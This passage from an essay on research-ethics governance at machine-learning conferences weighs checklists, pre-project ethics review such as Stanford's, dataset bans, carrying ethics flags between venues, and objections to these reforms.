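In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation of why organisations so often adopt rules that change little. An organisation needs the approval of governments, funders and the public, and it gains some of it by having the offices, policies and procedures they expect. When these fit badly with its daily work, the organisation adopts them anyway, lets its staff work as before and avoids inspecting them closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It doesn't require dishonesty, because managers can sincerely assume that staff follow the rules.

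The Marseille institute reported the same ethics approval number in more than 248 papers, which made the studies look reviewed, whatever happened to the participants. NeurIPS chairs reject any paper that lacks a checklist, but reviewers may ignore the answers, and nobody has to compare them with the study. On Meyer and Rowan's account, a conference should expect little from a new rule unless someone inspects what researchers did. This may be too pessimistic, since more than half of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect, even without inspection.

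### Missing levers

Conferences have no membership or licence to revoke, and their power to reject a paper is weaker because researchers can still post it as a preprint. Security conferences have sometimes published a controversial paper with a warning on its first page, but one senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that readers overlook the warning because the preprint doesn't include it.

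Company laboratories can put a method into a product without publishing it, and they need no grants. Some have their own review process. Microsoft's research ethics programme considers risks to society as well as to participants, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

The newest obstacle is the number of submissions. The NeurIPS main track grew from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If the conference's 641 ethics reviewers had given every main-track paper two reviews that year, each would have had to read about 67. Sending them only flagged papers would have reduced that to about four each, at the 2024 flag rate of 5.48%.

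For each of the ten mechanisms, the table lists the condition that made it work, or would have, and whether a conference meets that condition.

| Mechanism | Lever needed | Does a conference have it? | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Open records, and people who can still repair the harm | Mostly: many of those involved are still active | Fine wording with no deadline or money behind it |
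| Commissioned inquiry | Independent investigators with access to internal files | Yes for its own files, no for those of companies and armies | Investigators repeat what outsiders already know |
| Code of ethics | An outside body, such as a licensing board, that acts on breaches | No | Authors tick a box to say they have read it |
| Disciplinary hearing | Time, legal advice and a fair procedure | Hardly: chairs serve for a year | A lawsuit, or a verdict without due process |
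| Bright-line ban | A breach that others can detect, and a credible penalty | Yes for what appears in a paper | Authors redescribe the work or do not publish it |
| Expulsion | A membership worth keeping | No, though it can bar people from later editions | Authors submit elsewhere |
| Loss of certification | Employers who ask for the certificate | No | Not available |
| Publication condition | A document to check, and other venues with the same rule | Partly: each conference sets its own rules | Authors supply the document and change nothing else |
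| Review before the work starts | Control over money or permission to begin | No: funders and universities have it | Few authors use a voluntary service |
| Statement or checklist | Use at a moment when the work can still change | No: authors fill it in at submission | Authors copy the text or have a model write it |

A conference has the most power over what authors put in a paper and the least over how they start a project. It could extend that power, mostly by acting with other conferences or funders.

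### An inquiry into the field's past

An inquiry like the one that exposed the psychologists' association would need outsiders with access to a conference's files. NeurIPS and ICML hold reviews of rejected papers that their authors never made public, and all three conferences presumably have chairs' correspondence and agreements with sponsors. Investigators could find out whether any reviewer objected to DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M before journalists did, and how the chairs responded. They could also count military-funded papers, since NeurIPS now requires accepted papers to list third-party funding behind the work over the previous three years.

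An inquiry now would be better timed than the German medical inquiries were, because the people who built the datasets are still working and copies still circulate. Its findings could lead to something practical, such as a full list of the datasets' derivatives. They would probably be less dramatic than the psychologists' emails, since researchers used these datasets openly and there may be no secret agreement to uncover. Surveillance companies and armies know how they used the research, but they could refuse to answer.

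The anthropologists' Yanomami inquiry shows the danger of judging named people without an agreed procedure. Investigators would mostly avoid this danger if they examined only the conferences' own decisions. A conference could also start by auditing its published papers for withdrawn datasets and military funding, which costs less than an inquiry and needs nobody's permission.

### Reviewing projects before they start

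Stanford University has tested reviewing research projects while they can still change. Stanford scholars set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the effects on society that institutional review boards leave out, and its power over projects comes from grant money.

In the process Stanford University describes, researchers who apply for a participating grant attach a short statement of their project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The funder judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to support to a panel of faculty from several disciplines. The panel exchanges comments with the researchers for one to two weeks. It may raise new risks, suggest people to consult or ask for stronger safeguards, and the researchers answer in writing, often with specific commitments. The funder releases the money only when the process is complete.

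By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, and the scholars who run the review. The most common risks raised in the institute's projects were bias (80%), deliberate misuse (61%) and greater inequality (60%). Privacy came up in 45%. These rates are much higher than at conferences, where technical reviewers flag about one paper in twenty. Part of the reason is that every applicant to the institute has to name risks.

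One team planned software to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, they concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Monitoring users would be a change of procedure, which an impact statement does not require.

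In an evaluation of the review's first year, every researcher surveyed was willing to submit to it again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). Intervals this wide imply about 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who co-chairs the review, had expected complaints about "red tape", according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

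The 58% is not comparable with the 17% of traced ICLR resubmissions in which authors changed their methods or procedures. The Stanford researchers reported on their own conduct, some may have wanted to please a programme on which their grants depended, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The letter does not include the number of projects the panel advised against funding. Still, comments that arrive before data collection can lead to changes that are no longer possible at submission.

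Larger funders have run ethics reviews too. Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how two or more outside experts screened the proposals and how serious cases received a fuller assessment. At the European Research Council, staff first set aside proposals that raised no immediate issue, which reduced the experts' workload.

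Conferences don't control grant money, and funders' forms mostly cover benefits, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements (2021)* points out. Stanford HAI asked the National Science Foundation to have applicants also discuss potential harms. A conference could help by accepting the outcome of such a review in place of an ethics section, so authors who did this work early would have less to do later.

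Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences run early review by requiring an ethics pre-submission before authors can submit a full paper. If NeurIPS required this for every paper, it would receive tens of thousands of plans, many for projects that fail. At least four senior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that ethics committees had no capacity to advise on plans. A voluntary service may also miss the authors who most need advice, because they don't notice an ethical problem in their work.

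A conference could limit the requirement to projects that collect new data about identifiable people. Authors would file a dated plan for obtaining consent before starting the project, much as medical researchers register a trial. As a condition of publication, the requirement would also apply to company laboratories that wanted to publish.

### Rules that chairs can check

In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, and it published that number. The rule was new and followed similar policies at CVPR and other conferences. Chairs could establish negligence from their own records, but they cannot establish a breach of the ban on weapons research that way, because that ban depends on what the authors intended.

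NeurIPS keeps a list of withdrawn datasets, but it leaves authors to confirm with the creators that a dataset is still available. The conference could instead ask authors to name on the submission form every dataset they used, and have software compare the names with the list, including known derivatives and alternative spellings. A person would have to check each match, since the Code of Ethics makes an exception for audits. The software would miss withdrawn datasets that nobody has listed. It would also miss models that someone else trained on withdrawn data, unless authors had to name the models they started from.

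Other parts of the Code could become narrow bans. For example, the Code states that surveillance "should not be used to predict gender, race, sexuality" or other protected characteristics. A conference could reject any paper that trains a system to infer ethnicity from surveillance footage, with an exception for audits. Reviewers can tell from the experiments whether a paper did this, whatever its stated goal. The ban would have covered very little of the research behind surveillance patents, most of which concerns detecting and following people, but chairs could enforce it and report how often they did.

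Authors can also avoid one conference's rule by submitting to another. NeurIPS refuses some weapons research that ICML accepts if the paper discusses the risks. Medical journals dealt with this problem by adopting trial registration together. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could likewise adopt a shared rule, such as one that no paper may use a withdrawn dataset or its derivatives except to audit it. The computer vision conferences would have to join, because they publish much of the work on faces and pedestrians.

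### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues recommend above all that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would assess the concern. The new conference would not have to follow the earlier judgment, and its technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn the earlier scores, reviewers or venue.

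The proposal is compatible with current NeurIPS policy, which tells reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews because these could reveal the authors' names. But it should be amended so that authors have to disclose only flags that an ethics reviewer has confirmed. Many flags turn out to be mistaken, and without this change a single mistaken one could count against a paper for years. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research (2024)* warns that extra steps in review create opportunities for abuse, and a reviewer who wanted to delay a rival could misuse a flag that carries over to later submissions.

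Authors would also have a reason not to disclose earlier flags. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, required a statement on the use of generative AI in 2026, and its chairs found that some reviewers spent their time policing the policy instead of discussing the paper, a "difficult and unpleasant role" (FAccT, 2026). Disclosure of flags would be easier to verify than AI use, because NeurIPS, ICLR and FAccT all run their reviewing on OpenReview. If the conferences agreed to share the records, OpenReview's staff could match resubmissions with earlier flags and ask authors about any they had omitted.

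Some authors would need time to act on a concern before the decision. In 2026 FAccT gave 304 papers three and a half weeks for revision and accepted 216 of them (71%). The chairs judged the experiment largely successful, although it meant heavy workloads on a tight schedule, even with only 933 papers to review. NeurIPS could offer a similar revision period to the few papers with a confirmed ethical problem. Three weeks is enough to rerun experiments on another public dataset but not to collect a new one with consent.

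### A standing body and published outcomes

Half of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that conferences change their ethics guidelines every year. A senior interviewee said that every program chair wants to try something, and that the field conducts "a little too many experiments without evaluating them". A standing ethics body whose members serve overlapping terms of several years could maintain the list of datasets, keep the wording of the rules stable and record how chairs decided earlier cases.

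Interviewees rated the proposal for a single ethics committee across the four main security conferences 4.0 out of 5 on average. Even supporters doubted it was practical, because different organisations run the conferences and somebody would have to pay for the committee and answer for its decisions. They suggested a compromise in which a joint body sets the general policy and each conference handles its own cases. This arrangement would also suit machine learning, where no single organisation owns the large conferences.

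The body would need members from outside the field. USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and two interviewees described the arrangement as effective. The body would also need to be independent of sponsors, since a permanent ethics office can do more damage than a temporary one if it comes under outside influence, as the American Psychological Association's did. The security conference CCS posted a draft of its 2026 call for papers online for comment, an easy way to let affected researchers see a policy before it takes effect.

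Publishing yearly outcomes would be the easiest of these reforms. FAccT reported how many of its 2026 papers reached each stage, from 985 submissions to 325 acceptances. The NeurIPS chairs' account of 2025 is similarly open about reviewing but gives no figures on ethics review. A useful report would state how many papers were flagged, how many flags an ethics reviewer confirmed, how many conditions chairs imposed and how many authors met them. It would also reveal some of the abuse, since a high share of unfounded flags would show that reviewers were using them carelessly or tactically.

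Hantke and colleagues also suggest publishing anonymised accounts of rejections, so that authors can learn where the limits are. There are only one or two such rejections a year, so the authors' colleagues might recognise the paper. One senior interviewee was similarly worried about publishing ethics discussions, because researchers may admit in them to breaking a minor law. Conferences could release several years' cases together to make them harder to identify.

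### One paper, two processes

Suppose a university team develops a system that follows pedestrians from one camera to another. The team tests it on DukeMTMC-ReID, a dataset cropped from Duke's withdrawn video, and submits a paper to NeurIPS.

The literal wording of today's rule on withdrawn datasets doesn't cover the cropped version, so the team answers "Yes" to the checklist's question about the Code. The technical reviewers may not recognise the dataset, and even if one committee would flag the paper, another might well not.

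Suppose one reviewer does flag it, and an ethics reviewer asks for a different dataset. The team cannot upload a revised paper during the discussion, so they promise to make the change. NeurIPS, which rejects about three quarters of submissions, then rejects the paper for weak results, and nobody follows up on the promise. With the preprint still online, the team adds a paragraph on privacy and sends the paper to another conference, where the reviewers don't know about the flag.

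With the changes described above, the team could discover the problem months earlier. The shared list would include DukeMTMC-ReID alongside the original dataset, so a doctoral student choosing a benchmark could see that none of the participating conferences would accept results on it. If she missed the list, software would match the dataset's name against it at submission, and a member of the ethics committee would confirm that the paper was not an audit. The chairs would then give the team three weeks to repeat the experiments on other data.

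If NeurIPS still rejected the paper for weak results, the confirmed flag would stay on the confidential record. At the next conference, the authors would declare the consent concern and explain that they had replaced the data, and an ethics reviewer would check this. Both conferences would include the case in their yearly figures.

The amended process would change which data the team used but probably would not stop the project. NeurIPS could still publish the tracking method if the team tested it on footage of people who had agreed to take part, and a police force could still use it. A stricter rule against person tracking would also stop tracking research for driverless cars and sports. Neither process would cover a company that trained its product on Duke's video and published nothing, and a dishonest team could hide its use of the video by renaming the dataset.

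### Objections

NeurIPS has already been accused of political bias. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" over the short-lived sanctions rule of March 2026. The association also announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee reviewing and that the fallout outlasted the rule.

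NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said its corrected policy was consistent with those of the ACM and IEEE. That answers the charge about its motives, but the worry remains that a foundation in California makes the rules for everyone.

An ethics rule is easier to defend if it is based on what researchers did rather than where they work. The sanctions database included Megvii and CloudWalk, two companies that had tested software on Duke's data. A ban on withdrawn datasets would apply equally to their papers and to those of the Microsoft researchers who used MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft had taken it down. Researchers from any country could comply by choosing other data.

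Differing national laws are a harder problem. Security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that ethics boards vary by country and institution, and some doubted that the usual ethical frameworks reflect the field's cultural diversity. NeurIPS lets authors at institutions without a formal ethics procedure have colleagues review the study instead, and authors who could not comply with a law because it violates human rights may explain why. CCS no longer strictly requires board approval and asks authors to justify their conduct in their own words.

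This flexibility is fair to authors but makes compliance harder to check. NeurIPS also tells researchers to consult local law before they collect bulk surveillance data, which does little to protect people in countries that permit almost any surveillance. A condition shared by several conferences would therefore need its own minimum standard, such as requiring consent from people whose faces appear in new datasets.

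Some researchers fear that ethics rules will suppress useful work. One junior interviewee argued that an important security finding should not be rejected over how it was obtained, because rejection would keep the whole community from helping to find a fix. Hantke and colleagues add that other teams might unknowingly repeat a rejected study and cause the same harm. Most interviewees still favoured rejection as a last resort, and a former chair argued that without it people willing to act unethically would have no reason to stop. Anonymised accounts of rejected studies would partly address the concern, because they could warn other teams against repeating the experiments.

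Two interviewees objected that few submissions had raised serious ethical problems and that conferences should not burden every author because of them. Others predicted a backlash in which authors would do the minimum to comply. Hantke and colleagues would keep a compulsory section but let authors exempt themselves after considering whom the research affects, how it affects them, what reduces the harm, and why the study should go ahead. Authors could, however, exempt themselves as carelessly as they now fill in checklists. A dataset screen avoids much of this problem because it requires almost no work from authors who use ordinary data and doesn't depend on how well anyone writes about ethics.

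The last common objection is that refused work will appear elsewhere. Two interviewees dismissed it, one because papers in lesser venues have "basically no impact" and do little for a career. The junior one also expected smaller conferences to copy the leading ones in time. Their reasoning is less convincing in machine learning, where researchers read preprints and a rejected paper can still become influential. A shared condition could still deny authors the credit of publishing at a leading conference, which matters to a doctoral student looking for a job but much less to a company that already has customers for the method.
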